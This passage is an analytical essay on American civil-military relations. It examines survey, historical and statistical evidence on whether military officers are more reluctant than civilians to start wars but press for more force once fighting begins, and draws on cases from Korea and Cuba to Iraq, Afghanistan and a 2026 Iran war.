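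Officers' beliefs about public opinion could influence their advice. In *Soldiers, Pollsters, and International Crises*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) examines whether public opinion sways unelected officials when they advise on force. Most research on public opinion and foreign policy had focused on elected politicians instead. Lin-Greenberg points out that officers may have reasons to recommend what is popular, even though in theory they offer technical expertise without regard to polls. They may want to protect the standing of the armed forces, or they may think that the public's wishes ought to count in a democracy.

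An officer who does this can unintentionally mislead a president. Suppose she asks whether an operation is feasible, and he says no because he believes the public would abandon it after the first hundred deaths. Her pollsters then warn her about the public too. She may treat the two reports as independent evidence, although both rest on the same guess about voters. If Feaver and Gelpi are right about the myth, that guess is also too pessimistic.

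Researchers have studied the public's own views less than this debate might suggest. Zwald and Berejikian (2021), in *Is There a Public–Military Gap in the United States*, compared 470 active-duty officers with a representative sample of Americans on their basic beliefs about the proper role of military force and American engagement abroad. They call it the first evidence-based evaluation of the public–military gap. That is fair for general beliefs about foreign policy, though the Triangle Institute had already compared officers with the public on casualties. General beliefs are also a weaker guide to people's views on a particular crisis, because two people who agree that force should be a last resort can disagree about whether Congo has reached that point.

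### Where might the officers' views come from?

Robert Schub, Tyler Jost and Kaine Meshkin name two separate problems in the title of their 2022 article, *The Character and Origins of Military Attitudes on the Use of Force*. A president in a crisis needs to know only what views her generals hold, but anyone who wants to change those views, or predict whether they will last, also needs to know where they came from.

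Feaver and Gelpi accept that part of the gap arose because officers thought Congo and Iraq mattered less to the national interest and so were worth fewer lives, but a significant difference remained after they allowed for this. They also found that women accept fewer deaths than men, and older people fewer than younger people. The officers were younger than the other groups and included few women, so their age and sex should have raised the number of deaths they would accept.

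Officers may be cautious because they or their comrades would be the ones killed. Feaver and Gelpi found little sign that officers feared for their own lives. Officers in combat roles gave much the same answers as those in support roles, and younger officers, who are more likely to see combat, accepted more deaths than older ones. Having a friend or relative in the forces made people only slightly more averse to casualties. Feaver and Gelpi think a sense of responsibility for the troops is part of the explanation, and these findings don't rule that out. A colonel who would never be in the firing line may still have to order hundreds of people into it. Responsibility grows with rank, which would explain why older officers accepted fewer deaths.

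**Career incentives.** Senior officers also have more to lose. Feaver and Gelpi suspect that a "zero-defect" mentality, in which any death meant an operation had failed, had spread among them, and that they feared civilians would abandon the military once casualties mounted. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone Than Statesmen?* suggests that officers may also be cautious because civilians can punish them for failure. The survey cannot separate these motives from responsibility for the troops, because it questioned officers only once, and age, rank and generation are closely linked in such a sample. It does give some reason to doubt that fear of punishment is the whole explanation. Officers did not risk a promotion by answering questions about a hypothetical mission to Congo, and veterans, whose military careers were over, shared their views.

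**Expertise.** Officers know more about war than most civilians, which might make them more cautious, because they know what can go wrong, or more confident, because they know what their forces can do. *Military Experience and Casualty Sensitivity in Elite Discourse* (2025) proposes that expertise makes people's views steadier but does not by itself make them hawks or doves. It used computers to analyse 36,456 speeches that members of Congress gave about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan between 2001 and 2014, checking whether members spoke more negatively after casualties in the communities they represented. It found strong evidence that members who had not served did so, which fits the prediction that veterans would react less.

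This is compatible with the Triangle Institute survey, in which people with military experience tolerated fewer deaths. The survey measured a limit that people set in advance, while the speeches show how people reacted to actual deaths. An officer who would accept up to 300 deaths in Congo and expected 200 would not be surprised by the first 50. A civilian who would accept 500 but expected ten might change her mind at 50, well below her limit.

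The speeches don't show whether veterans are steadier because of what they know about war. The theory relies on both this knowledge and veterans' status as people who have it. A veteran in Congress may privately be as shaken as anyone else but feel less pressure to show it, because voters rarely accuse a former soldier of not caring about soldiers.

The difference may come from selection, with the armed forces attracting people who already think this way. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* makes a similar point about party affiliation, that if officers are more often Republican than other Americans, this does not show that service made them Republicans. The elite officers surveyed by the Triangle Institute had been selected twice, first when they volunteered and again when their superiors judged them promising. If the military promotes cautious people, its officer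 corps will look cautious even if service doesn't change anyone's views.

The rival account is socialisation, in which training and experience change people's views. Horowitz and Stam, for instance, treat a leader's military background as an experience that shapes how he later judges the usefulness of force. A single survey of serving officers cannot distinguish between the two accounts. The cleanest test would be to survey people before they join and again years later, and to do the same with similar people who never join.

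For *The moral foundations of restraint*, Bell, Gift and Monten (2022) surveyed different cohorts of army cadets in 12 training battalions at American universities. They asked how far to protect foreign civilians when doing so would reduce military advantage or endanger the cadets' own troops. Cadets who leaned Democratic generally gave more weight to protecting civilians than those who leaned Republican. This gap was smaller, but still present, among cadets with sustained training, so some of it evidently comes from moral views they held before joining. Training may have narrowed the gap by changing cadets' views, but because the study compared different cohorts, it cannot rule out that cadets who disliked the training had left. The survey also covered how to fight rather than when, and officers' views on the two may have different origins.

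Evidence on a different issue, domestic protest, suggests that long service matters. American officers supported armed responses to protest only if the police were in charge. The officers who had served longest held this view most strongly, and veterans did not share it. Either the view grows with service and fades afterwards, or the people who hold it stay in longer. Veterans are therefore not always good stand-ins for serving officers, even though the two groups agreed in the Triangle Institute survey.

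The veterans in that survey might have offered a way to test whether people who volunteer for the military already hold different views. The United States drafted men until 1973, so some older veterans had not chosen to serve. If drafted veterans and volunteers held the same views, and both differed from men of the same age who had never served, selection by volunteering would be a poor explanation for the difference. Grouping all veterans together prevents that comparison.

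### From a questionnaire to a crisis

The limits in the table give a rough estimate of when a president and her top general would disagree if each held the average view of their group. If they both expected 100 deaths in a Congo operation, each could accept it, and at 1,000 each would reject it. They would disagree only if they expected between 284 and 484 deaths. The range is much wider for Iraq, from about 6,000 to 19,000 deaths, and almost disappears for Taiwan.

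Within that range, the general has a motive to exaggerate. If he expects 350 deaths in Congo and says so, the president will go ahead, even though he privately thinks that is too many. If he says 600, she will call the operation off. A survey can show that an officer has this motive, but not whether he would act on it.

The question also took for granted two matters on which presidents most need advice. It assumed that the president had already decided to send troops and that the deaths would achieve the goal, so respondents did not have to consider whether she should send them or whether they might lose. A general who thinks Taiwan is worth 17,000 lives may still advise against fighting for it because he expects to lose. Another may think Congo is barely worth 300 and still truthfully tell the president that the mission would be quick, with few deaths.

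People may also misjudge how they would react to casualties. Feaver and Gelpi warned that guessing one's reaction is different from seeing the body bags, and that nobody should expect support for a mission to vanish as soon as deaths pass the average number respondents said they would accept. Officers have more experience to guess from than civilians. But the survey predates the September 2001 attacks and the long wars that followed, and the officers' recent experience at the time was of short operations with few American deaths.

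The peacekeeping mission in Bosnia in the 1990s is consistent with the officers' answers. According to Feaver and Gelpi, preventing American casualties became an official goal of the mission, as important as restoring peace or even more so, and as a result troops did not pursue war criminals aggressively. But they hold civilian leaders partly responsible for any zero-defect mentality, and the Clinton administration had its own political reasons to avoid deaths. Bolder generals probably would not have changed the mission much if the White House had been just as worried about casualties.

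## Does the American record show caution before a war and escalation within it?

The American record offers stronger evidence that officers are cautious before a war than that they favor escalation within it. Between about 1969 and 1999, senior officers were regularly more reluctant than civilians to begin an operation, but in the first two decades of the Cold War they often wanted force when presidents refused it. The evidence that officers want more force once a war has begun comes from fewer decisions, and some of it can be explained another way. Most scholars who claim that officers show both tendencies rely on two studies. The political scientist Richard Betts compared what officers and civilians recommended in Cold War crises. Christopher Gelpi and Peter Feaver asked whether the United States behaves differently when more of its politicians are veterans.

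### What officers advised in Cold War crises

*Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (Betts 1991, first published in 1977) examines twenty decisions about whether to intervene and ten about whether to escalate, including decisions on Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Betts included a crisis if senior policymakers considered sending American forces into combat, whether or not they did so, because a list of wars would omit any case in which an officer talked a president out of one.

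Betts compared military advice with the views of leading civilians and looked at each service separately. He found that officers were about as willing as civilians to intervene, but usually wanted more force once Americans were fighting. A reviewer in *Foreign Affairs* credited him with disproving the common belief that soldiers are more aggressive than civilians. Disproving that belief does not establish Huntington's thesis of military conservatism, since both would be false if officers and civilians mostly agreed.

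The services often gave different advice, and army chiefs tended to be the most wary. In 1954, when Vietnamese forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, the French asked Washington for help. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured American air strikes. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, argued that bombing would not be enough and that his troops would have to follow. President Eisenhower decided not to intervene. A scholar recording the military's advice in 1954 therefore has to choose between Radford's view and Ridgway's.

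Betts also concluded that military advice had the most influence when officers opposed using force. Presidents found it much harder to order an operation that their generals thought would fail than to turn down one that the generals wanted.

### Counting the disagreements

A dissertation by David Tier of Duke University (2021) extends this kind of evidence to 2016. It covers 44 American decisions on whether to use force, starting with the Berlin airlift of 1948, and draws on earlier lists by Betts, Feaver and Michael Desch. Tier left out small operations and arguments about how to fight. Civilians and officers agreed in 18 cases and disagreed in 26, of which civilians got their way in 22 and officers in four.

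Tier records whether the United States used force and whose view prevailed, and the direction of most disagreements follows from that. If civilians prevailed and the country did not fight, for example, the officers had presumably wanted to. Sorting his cases in this way, and using his own description of those in which he thinks officers resisted civilians, gives the following counts:

| Period | Officers and civilians agreed | Officers more reluctant | Officers wanted force and civilians refused | Direction unclear |
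|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1968 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 1969–1999 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2001–2016 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Officers were more reluctant than civilians to use force in 15 cases and more willing in eight. This apparent support for military conservatism comes mostly from the years 1969 to 1999, which account for ten of the 15 cases. Before 1969, officers were more willing in six cases and more reluctant in three. The six include two crises over islands in the Taiwan Strait and two over Berlin. The later cases in which officers were more reluctant include Lebanon, Bosnia, Haiti and Kosovo.

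The change has at least two possible explanations. Officers who had fought in Vietnam may have learned to distrust limited wars, which would make their caution specific to their generation. Or officers' priorities may have stayed the same while the crises changed. The early crises mostly involved the Soviet Union, China or their allies, and many of the later ones were civil wars or humanitarian emergencies, which officers in the Triangle Institute survey thought less worth fighting over. The counts cannot separate these explanations, because the Vietnam generation reached high command at about the same time as missions in such crises became common.

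The counts are also uncertain because they depend on who represents each side. Tier treats either the president or most of the president's close advisers as "the civilians". In four cases, including Dien Bien Phu, he describes officers as resisting civilians who wanted to fight, but also records that civilians prevailed and the country did not fight. Both statements can be true if the advisers wanted war and the president didn't. "The military" can likewise mean the chairman, most of the Joint Chiefs or the commander in the region. In the Berlin crisis of 1948, the American commander in Germany proposed sending an armed convoy through the Soviet blockade, but the chiefs in Washington thought it too dangerous. Reclassifying a few such cases would change the early totals, but it would take a great many to erase the run of ten between 1969 and 1999.

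Officers who opposed force prevailed over civilians who wanted it in disputes about Laos in 1962, North Korea's shooting down of an American spy plane in 1969, Nicaragua in 1983 and Bosnia in 1992. Tier found no case in which officers who wanted force prevailed over civilians who did not. This fits Betts's conclusion that generals can stop a war more easily than they can start one. However, if a general persuades a reluctant president to fight, or an eager one to hold back, the case counts as one of the 18 agreements. The method can therefore detect officers who overrode or obstructed civilians, but not officers who persuaded them.

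Tier also asked whether the officers' caution was wise. He judges that officers shirked in seven cases, always to avoid using force, and that all seven turned out well for the United States, compared with 82 percent of all 44 cases. This result is less impressive given how he scored the cases. The country stayed out in six of the seven, and Tier counts staying out as a success if no similar operation became necessary later. Under that rule, ignoring a massacre would count as a success as long as no later president intervened. Officers openly won the argument in four cases, and three of those turned out well, but four cases are too few to show whether their judgement was better or worse than the civilians'.

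### Veterans in office and American disputes

Betts and Tier had to reconstruct what people said in private. Gelpi and Feaver (2002) avoided this in their statistical study, *Speak softly and carry a big stick?*, by using politicians' military service, which anyone can look up. They compared the share of veterans among political leaders in the cabinet and Congress with the militarised disputes that the United States took part in between 1816 and 1992.

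They asked whether the United States became more or less likely to initiate a dispute as the share of veterans rose, and how much force it used in the disputes it had initiated. Data sets of this kind usually rank levels of force from threats, through displays such as moving a fleet, to the actual use of force and then war.

As the share of veterans rose, the United States became less likely to initiate disputes, but it used more force in those it did initiate. A decade after the study, Feaver and Gelpi (2013) wrote in *Hagel and the Veteran Effect* that both effects were substantial even after they accounted for the usual predictors of conflict. In research on disputes, these typically include the balance of power between the two countries, whether they are allies and whether both are democracies. Without such controls, a run of peaceful years under veterans might only mean that the country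 had few strong enemies.

A "substantial" effect on disputes can still be a small change in probability, because disputes are rare. If the United States had a 4 percent chance of initiating a dispute with any given country in a year, and a rise in the share of veterans cut that to 2 percent, the risk for each country would fall by only two percentage points. But if a dispute were possible with 50 countries, the expected number of disputes would fall from two a year to one, a noticeable drop.

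The two effects also work against each other. If a government with many veterans starts half as many disputes, it will fight less overall unless each dispute is at least twice as likely to lead to fighting. Whether veterans in office make the country more peaceful depends on which effect is larger, and on whether one counts disputes, battles or deaths.

### Are veterans a fair substitute for officers?

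The study covers politicians who once served, although the claim is about generals who advise. Gelpi and Feaver connect the two through the Triangle Institute survey, in which veterans answered much as serving officers did. In their later, slightly more qualified account, veterans' views generally fell between those of officers and those of civilian leaders who had never served, but closer to the officers'. If only views mattered, veterans in office would then have a weaker version of whatever effect generals have.

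But veterans in government have different jobs from generals, and somewhat different views. A senator who served two years as a draftee doesn't write war plans or have to explain why the troops were unprepared if an operation fails. Unlike a general, the senator can also vote on the war and its funding. The share of veterans in government is therefore good evidence on whether military experience changes what politicians do, but weaker evidence on how officers advise.

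A count of the veterans in a cabinet also combines those who saw combat with those who didn't, and the two groups might behave very differently. Horowitz and Stam studied more than 2,500 heads of state and found that those who had served without seeing combat were among the most likely to start disputes and wars.

If veterans in Congress restrain the country, they should presumably vote differently from other members. The evidence on this is mixed. Good Authority's *Does it matter that so few congressmen are veterans?* reports research by William Bianco, who found that having served makes only a minor difference to how members vote and doubted that the decline in veterans would change many outcomes. Tier likewise found a small but distinct difference on military issues in the House between 2013 and 2019. Small differences could still matter in a close vote on war, and members can also influence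 a president without voting, for instance by warning her privately that they would oppose an attack. But presidents handle most militarised disputes without a vote in Congress, and the cabinet is better placed than Congress to influence their decisions.

*Out of the Service, Into the House* found a clearer effect in votes on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Members with military experience were more likely than others to support closer oversight of the wars and limits on how long troops could be deployed. If veterans simply wanted more force once a war had begun, they might have opposed such limits. But the votes were more about the burden on soldiers than about how heavily to attack, and a veteran could consistently want both shorter tours and heavier bombing.

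Danielle Lupton, in *Military Service and Elite Decision-Making*, objects that studies of veterans in politics have not considered self-selection into the armed forces. She uses the Vietnam draft lottery, which ranked young men for conscription by randomly drawn birth dates, to separate the effect of service from the effect of choosing to serve. She compares draft-age men who served and later sat in the House with those who sat in the House without having served, from the 1970s to the 2010s. The lottery is a much better basis for comparison than a count of all veterans, although men with low numbers, who were called first, could still avoid service through student deferments or medical exemptions.

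### Few wars, few generations

The share of veterans in American politics changes slowly, and mostly because of wars. Civil War veterans filled Congress in the late nineteenth century and left as they aged. Veterans of the two world wars later took their place. *Veterans and the Post 9/11 Cohort* (2020) reports that veterans' share of Congress peaked at 73 percent in 1971–73 and was 18.8 percent in 2017–19. Good Authority instead gives about 70 percent for most of the Cold War and a peak of 80 percent in 1977. Both sources show a large and steady fall after the peak.

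The share of veterans changed sharply only a few times in the 177 years that Gelpi and Feaver's data cover, so anything else that changed at the same times could explain the difference in disputes. A country that has just fought a huge war has many veterans and may also be tired of fighting. During the Cold War the United States had even more veterans, and it also faced a nuclear-armed rival, which gave any president a reason not to start small fights that might grow. Statistical controls can remove the effect of a rival's strength, which scholars have measured, but there is no good measure of how tired of war Americans were in 1875.

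The result on escalation can also depend heavily on a few episodes. Few disputes go beyond threats and shows of force, so the rare ones that become wars strongly influence any estimate of how much force a government uses. Leaving out one war at a time would show how much the estimate depends on each, and leaving out a whole era, such as the Cold War, would be a stricter test.

Gelpi and Feaver predicted that fewer veterans would mean more interventions. Their data end in 1992, and the share of veterans fell sharply afterward, so the years since then provide a partial test. The United States went on to use force in Afghanistan, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which fits the prediction about initiation. But the collapse of the Soviet Union had also made intervention much safer, and the attacks of September 2001 would probably have led any government to invade Afghanistan.

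The record gives less support to the other half of the prediction, that governments with fewer veterans should use force more sparingly once they have decided to fight. The 1999 air campaign over Kosovo fits, since President Clinton ruled out a ground invasion at the start. But the United States invaded Iraq and overthrew its regime in 2003, when Congress had far fewer veterans than it did during the Cold War.

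### Would cautious leaders escalate more anyway?

A simpler explanation for why governments with more veterans use more force is that cautious leaders enter only serious disputes, which are more likely to turn violent whoever is in charge. If so, the escalation in the data would result from the disputes these leaders choose to enter, and would not be evidence that they prefer heavier force.

Suppose a country faces ten minor and ten serious confrontations over ten years. If it enters a minor one, shooting follows 20 percent of the time, and if it enters a serious one, 70 percent of the time, no matter who governs. A government with few veterans enters all 20 and can expect shooting in nine, or 45 percent. A government with many veterans enters two minor and eight serious confrontations and can expect shooting in six, or 60 percent. The second government ends up in less fighting overall but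 appears more inclined to escalate, even though both would act the same way once in a given confrontation.

A rival government that believes a cabinet of veterans will fight hard whenever it fights may give way early in most disputes and resist only when its own stakes are very high. The remaining disputes would then be the dangerous ones, even if the cabinet had not been selective itself.

The best evidence against the selection explanation comes from the Triangle Institute survey rather than the dispute data. Officers in the survey preferred decisive force to limited steps, and Feaver and Gelpi report that elite veterans did too. The groups differed more on this question than on which missions deserved force. Respondents had not chosen which crises to enter, so selection of disputes cannot explain their answers.

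The survey therefore makes it likely that the preference for heavier force is real, but it does not show how much of the escalation in the historical record comes from that preference and how much from selection. Scholars could better separate the two by comparing disputes with similar stakes, if they could measure the stakes without looking at how violent the dispute became. They could also study disputes that another country started, because American leaders had less choice about entering them. Statistical models that estimate entry and escalation together are another option, but they work best with a factor that affects whether a government enters a dispute but not how hard it then fights, and it is difficult to think of one.

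This objection applies less to Betts's evidence on escalation, because he compared officers and civilians who were advising on the same decision and faced the same stakes. But ten escalation decisions are few, and those taken within a single war are not independent, because they usually involved the same generals and the same president. In Korea the officers were divided. MacArthur pressed to attack China, while the Joint Chiefs supported Truman's decision to dismiss him.

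### Cuba, 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the strongest counterexample to the claim that officers are cautious about starting wars. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs recommended a surprise air attack and preparations for an invasion. When President John F. Kennedy met them on 19 October, he was leaning towards a naval blockade. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the air force, told him that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy imposed it anyway. On 28 October the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

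Kennedy and most of his advisers, like the chiefs, favoured an air strike on the first day of the crisis. Many of the civilians changed their minds over the following days. The chiefs did not, and several civilians, including the former secretary of state Dean Acheson and the head of the CIA, John McCone, also continued to argue for a strike.

Feaver and Gelpi's account can explain part of this. Nuclear missiles 90 miles from Florida were the kind of direct threat that officers in their survey thought worth fighting over, and an air attack followed by an invasion is a decisive use of force, while a blockade is a limited step. On this view, officers are cautious about missions they consider optional and want overwhelming force for the rest. The explanation is plausible, but it narrows the claim a good deal and means that officers may not be cautious in a confrontation with a nuclear power,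 when caution would be most valuable.

It is also unclear whether the chiefs were recommending initiation or escalation. An air attack would have been the first use of force in the crisis. But the United States had backed an invasion by Cuban exiles the year before, and an officer might have regarded the missiles as the latest move in a conflict already under way. If scholars can classify Cuba as an escalation because the officers were aggressive, the claim that officers are cautious before a war and aggressive within it can never be proved wrong. Scholars need to decide when a conflict began before they look at what the officers said.

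The case also shows that the officers' position can't always be inferred from the counts above. Tier accurately records Cuba as a disagreement in which the United States used force and civilians prevailed. That would suggest the officers had opposed force, but they had wanted much more of it. The table therefore marks Cuba as one of three cases whose direction is unclear.

A count of cases also gives Cuba the same weight as Grenada. The Soviet Union had many more troops in Cuba than American intelligence believed, and Americans learned only decades later that those troops had short-range nuclear weapons. If Kennedy had followed the chiefs' advice to invade, the Soviet troops might have used them against the landing force. An adviser who is cautious in ten small crises and reckless in one like Cuba would score well in the table but still be very dangerous.

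*Informing the Leader*, a study of advisers in American Cold War crises, gives a reason not to generalise from LeMay either. It disputes the common idea that diplomats recommend diplomacy and officers recommend force because of where they work, and proposes that an adviser's position matters mainly for the information he brings. During the Cuban missile crisis, the chiefs could tell Kennedy how many sorties an attack would need, and the air force could not promise to destroy every missile. That information counted against an air strike, although the people who supplied it favoured one.

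### Iraq, 2002–03

Forty years later the roles seemed reversed. The publisher's summary of *Choosing Your Battles* describes senior officers who "appeared reluctant to use force" against Iraq, while the most hawkish officials in the government were civilians who had never served. Vice President Dick Cheney and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, fit that description, but Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, does not, because he had been a navy pilot. Colin Powell, a retired general who was by then a civilian official as secretary of state, warned President George W. Bush in August 2002 about the burden of occupying Iraq.

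Tier nevertheless records Iraq in 2003 as a case of agreement between civilians and officers. The two accounts are compatible, because an officer can be reluctant without advising against a war. The serving chiefs did not advise Bush against invading. Their open disputes with Rumsfeld were mainly about how many troops to send, and Tier's study excludes such disputes.

The best-known of these disputes became public in February 2003, when General Eric Shinseki, the head of the army, told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Two days later, Wolfowitz told Congress that such estimates were "wildly off the mark". A suspicious civilian could have thought Shinseki had inflated his number to discourage the war, as in Feaver's theory. But an officer who had accepted the war and wanted enough troops to win it could equally have given the same number.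 The disorder that followed the invasion persuaded many people that Shinseki had been right about the troops, but it does not show whether he had wanted the war.

Other officers made their opposition clear only after retiring. Lieutenant General Gregory Newbold, director of operations for the Joint Chiefs' staff, left in 2002 and wrote in 2006 that he regretted not having challenged the plans for war more openly. Scholars who count private doubts will find more military caution than those who count formal advice, but formal advice is the better measure of what a president was told before deciding. If private doubts were as common as the later accounts suggest, the officers' caution did little to restrain Bush, because most of them kept it from him. Tier cites critics who blame this silence on the Bush administration's treatment of senior officers, and others who blame a military system that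 promotes people who avoid dissent.

A later decision to escalate the Iraq War runs against the second half of the claim. By late 2006 the occupation was failing, and Bush proposed to send more troops. General George Casey, the commander in Iraq, and most of the Joint Chiefs were doubtful. Bush overruled them and replaced Casey with General David Petraeus, who favoured the increase. Chuck Hagel, a senator and Vietnam veteran, also opposed it. Feaver and Gelpi acknowledge that his position was not typical of veterans, and suggest that his opposition to the whole war may explain it.

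Afghanistan followed the expected pattern more closely in 2009. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander there, asked for about 40,000 more troops, and President Obama, who had never served in the military, sent 30,000 and announced a date for starting to bring them home.

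## Why would officers who opposed a war want more force once it began?

An officer can advise against a war and later ask for more troops without changing his mind if he thinks a small war is worse than either peace or a large one. He may also become more optimistic about the war once he is fighting it, or fear being blamed for a defeat. These explanations lead to different predictions about what he will advise and when.

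### All or nothing

Many American officers came out of the Korean War believing that limited war was the worst choice available. *Korea, the Never-Again Club, and Indochina* (Petraeus, 1987) describes the limits they resented. Washington let American aircraft bomb only the southern half of the bridges over the Yalu River, between North Korea and China, and did not let them chase enemy planes across it. More than 54,000 Americans died in a war that ended in a draw. Journalists gave the name "Never-Again Club" to the army generals who were determined not to repeat the experience. These generals thought the United States should stay out of wars in Southeast Asia unless it was ready to fight all-out and finish before the public lost patience.

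Officers adopted this rule for different reasons. Those Betts calls absolutists thought any limit on how to fight was foolish. Those he calls pragmatists accepted limits. But President Eisenhower had cut conventional forces to rely on nuclear weapons, so the pragmatists feared that a small war in Asia would use up troops needed in Europe.

The advice on Indochina in 1954 combined reluctance to enter a war with a preference for heavy force. General Ridgway's staff estimated that victory would take the equivalent of seven to twelve divisions, depending on whether the French stayed and the Chinese intervened. On 26 May, after Dien Bien Phu had fallen, the Joint Chiefs told the defence secretary in a memorandum that Indochina had no "decisive military objectives" and that sending more than token forces would be a serious diversion. They also put considerable emphasis on an offensive against China,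 and on using atomic weapons if that seemed militarily advantageous. Petraeus concludes that most of the chiefs objected only to limited intervention. But he also describes the memorandum as an uneasy compromise between the chiefs, so it does not show that any one general was both reluctant to enter the war and in favour of heavy force.

After Vietnam, this outlook became close to official doctrine. In November 1984 Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, set out six tests for sending troops into combat. Vital interests had to be at stake, the government had to intend to win and commit enough force to do so, and it needed clear objectives. It also had to keep adjusting its forces to those objectives, be reasonably sure of support from the public and Congress, and use force only as a last resort. Colin Powell, then Weinberger's military assistant, later put more weight on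 overwhelming force. Most of Weinberger's tests make a war harder to start, but the requirement to commit enough force to win makes any war that does start larger.

Suppose a general rates staying out of a war at 0, a large war at −2 and a small war at −6. He rates abandoning a war once it has begun at −4, because the country would have lost lives and reputation for nothing. Before the war he advises the president to stay out. If she starts a small war anyway, his best remaining choice is a large one, so he asks for reinforcements. If she refuses them, he would rather leave (−4) than continue the small war (−6). If this explanation is right, such a general will have asked for a large force before the war, and will want to go home if he cannot have a large increase during it.

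### Pessimism before a war, optimism within it

Van Evera holds that officers are too gloomy in peacetime and too hopeful in wartime. If so, their forecast changes once a war begins, not their preference. Both errors would serve the armed forces' interests, because a gloomy forecast in peacetime helps to justify a bigger army and a hopeful one during a war protects the claim that force works.

A forecast that improves when the fighting starts, although the evidence has not, would be a sign of unfounded optimism. Van Evera cites President Kennedy's complaint, as paraphrased by the journalist David Halberstam, that he could not believe what the military told him about Vietnam and had to read the newspapers to find out what was happening. More ordinary self-interest could produce the same optimism, because a commander who reports on the war is also reporting on his own performance.

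Optimism does not always lead an officer to ask for more force. A commander who thinks he is winning may see no need for reinforcements. Van Evera's claim is about prolonging wars, not enlarging them.

### Gambling for resurrection

The best-known account of how fear of blame can prolong a war is *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994), by the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke. Economists also use "gambling for resurrection" to describe the owners of a nearly bankrupt bank making very risky loans, because the owners keep the profits if the loans pay off and others bear most of the losses if they don't. In Downs and Rocke's model, the citizens are the principal and the leader is their agent. Citizens cannot see everything the leader knew when she decided, so they judge her largely by results.

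Suppose voters will remove a president who loses a war and keep one who wins it. The war is going badly. If she settles now, the country loses 10 and voters treat the settlement as a defeat. If she escalates, she has a 20 percent chance of winning with no further loss to the country and an 80 percent chance of a bigger defeat in which the country loses 30. The country loses 24 on average if she escalates (80 percent of 30), so settling is better for the country. But she is certain to lose office if she settles and has a 20 percent chance of keeping it if she escalates. She escalates because voters would remove her after either defeat, and the size of the defeat doesn't change that.

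If voters were more forgiving, so that she had a 30 percent chance of staying in office after a settlement, she would settle. In the model, she also has a reason to avoid starting a war she might lose, because she would lose office if defeated.

The model is about the leader, but it can also apply to a general whose career depends on the result. A commander who expects to be remembered for losing may want one more offensive for the same reason as the president. An officer who opposed the war has less need to gamble, because he can point to his warnings. If those warnings give him an even chance of keeping his good name after a settlement, he would do worse to fight on for a one in five chance of victory. The model is therefore weakest at explaining officers who opposed the war, unless they failed to put their objections on record.

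| Explanation | Advice before the war | Advice when the war goes badly | If the president refuses more force |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Stay out or send a very large force | Increase the force a great deal | Leave |
| Wartime optimism | Expect trouble | The war is going better than it looks | Carry on |
| Gambling for resurrection | Avoid wars that might be lost | Try something risky that might still win | Carry on and put off the defeat |

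### Vietnam, 1964–65

The Joint Chiefs did not oppose fighting in Vietnam, so we can use the case to test only why officers wanted more force than civilians. In 1964 General LeMay and Wallace Greene, the head of the Marines, pressed for heavy bombing of North Vietnam, and the chiefs drew up a list of 94 targets. President Johnson waited until early 1965 to begin sustained bombing and then increased it gradually.

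The chiefs' dislike of gradual bombing is consistent with the all-or-nothing explanation, but their later behaviour is harder to reconcile with it. The historian and army officer H. R. McMaster argues in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that they thought gradual pressure inadequate but went along with it, hoping for larger measures later. If they had preferred leaving to fighting a small war, we would expect them to have told Johnson to choose between a large war and none.

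General Harold K. Johnson, the head of the army, comes closer to the expected pattern. He doubted that bombing would work, and in March 1965 he estimated that winning could take 500,000 troops and five years. He still supported the build-up and wanted the president to call up the reserves, which the president refused to do that July.

Optimism explains little of the escalation in 1965. General William Westmoreland, the commander in Vietnam, asked for a force of 44 battalions that June because he thought the South Vietnamese army was close to collapse. His best-known optimistic statement came in November 1967, when he told an audience in Washington that the end was coming into view. By then the war was already very large, and the question was whether to continue it.

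President Johnson looks more like a gambler than his generals do. In May 1964 he told his national security adviser that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for but didn't think the country could get out. He remembered how Republicans had blamed Truman for the communist victory in China. Yet he won a landslide in November 1964, and in February 1965 his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, advised him that getting out would carry the least political risk in 1965. If Humphrey was right, Johnson could have survived a settlement politically. The model can still describe him, because his choice depended on his beliefs about his chances.

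### Afghanistan in 2009 and Iraq in 2006–07

General McChrystal had commanded in Afghanistan for about two months when he warned in August 2009 that the mission would probably fail without more troops. He was pessimistic about the war as it stood but hopeful about what reinforcements could do. Both an honest adviser and an over-optimistic one could hold those views. A wish to avoid blame is a poor explanation for his request, since neither he nor Obama had an earlier failure of his own in that war to make up for.

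McChrystal's request also shows that "more force" can mean different things, because he wanted more soldiers but less bombing. That July he had told his troops to restrict air strikes, since killing Afghan civilians was turning people against them. The all-or-nothing explanation does not fit the outcome well. He and the chiefs accepted fewer troops than he had requested and a withdrawal date, a limited step of the kind Powell's doctrine warned against. Military leaders were also divided over how many troops to send, and General James Cartwright, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped develop a smaller option of about 20,000 troops.

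The officers who doubted the surge, President Bush's plan to send more troops to Iraq, had several reasons. General Casey thought more American troops would make Iraqi forces dependent on them and delay the handover he was planning. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told senators in November 2006 that the commanders he had asked in Iraq did not think more troops would help much. The Joint Chiefs worried that the surge would exhaust the army and leave nothing for another crisis. Bush met them at the Pentagon in December, offered to enlarge the army and the Marines, and then sent five more brigades.

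Casey is hard to explain as a general gambling for resurrection. His own strategy was failing, so he had more to gain than anyone from a last gamble, yet he opposed escalation. Optimism explains his choice better, because if he believed the handover was working, he had no reason to ask for another 20,000 or 30,000 soldiers. Bush fits the gambling model more closely, although he could not run for re-election and was risking his reputation and his party's prospects instead. General Petraeus, who led the surge, had written about the Never-Again Club when he was a major.

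### The Iran war of 2026

General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reportedly warned President Donald Trump about a war with Iran before it began and about escalation afterward. Most of what is known about his advice comes from unnamed officials.

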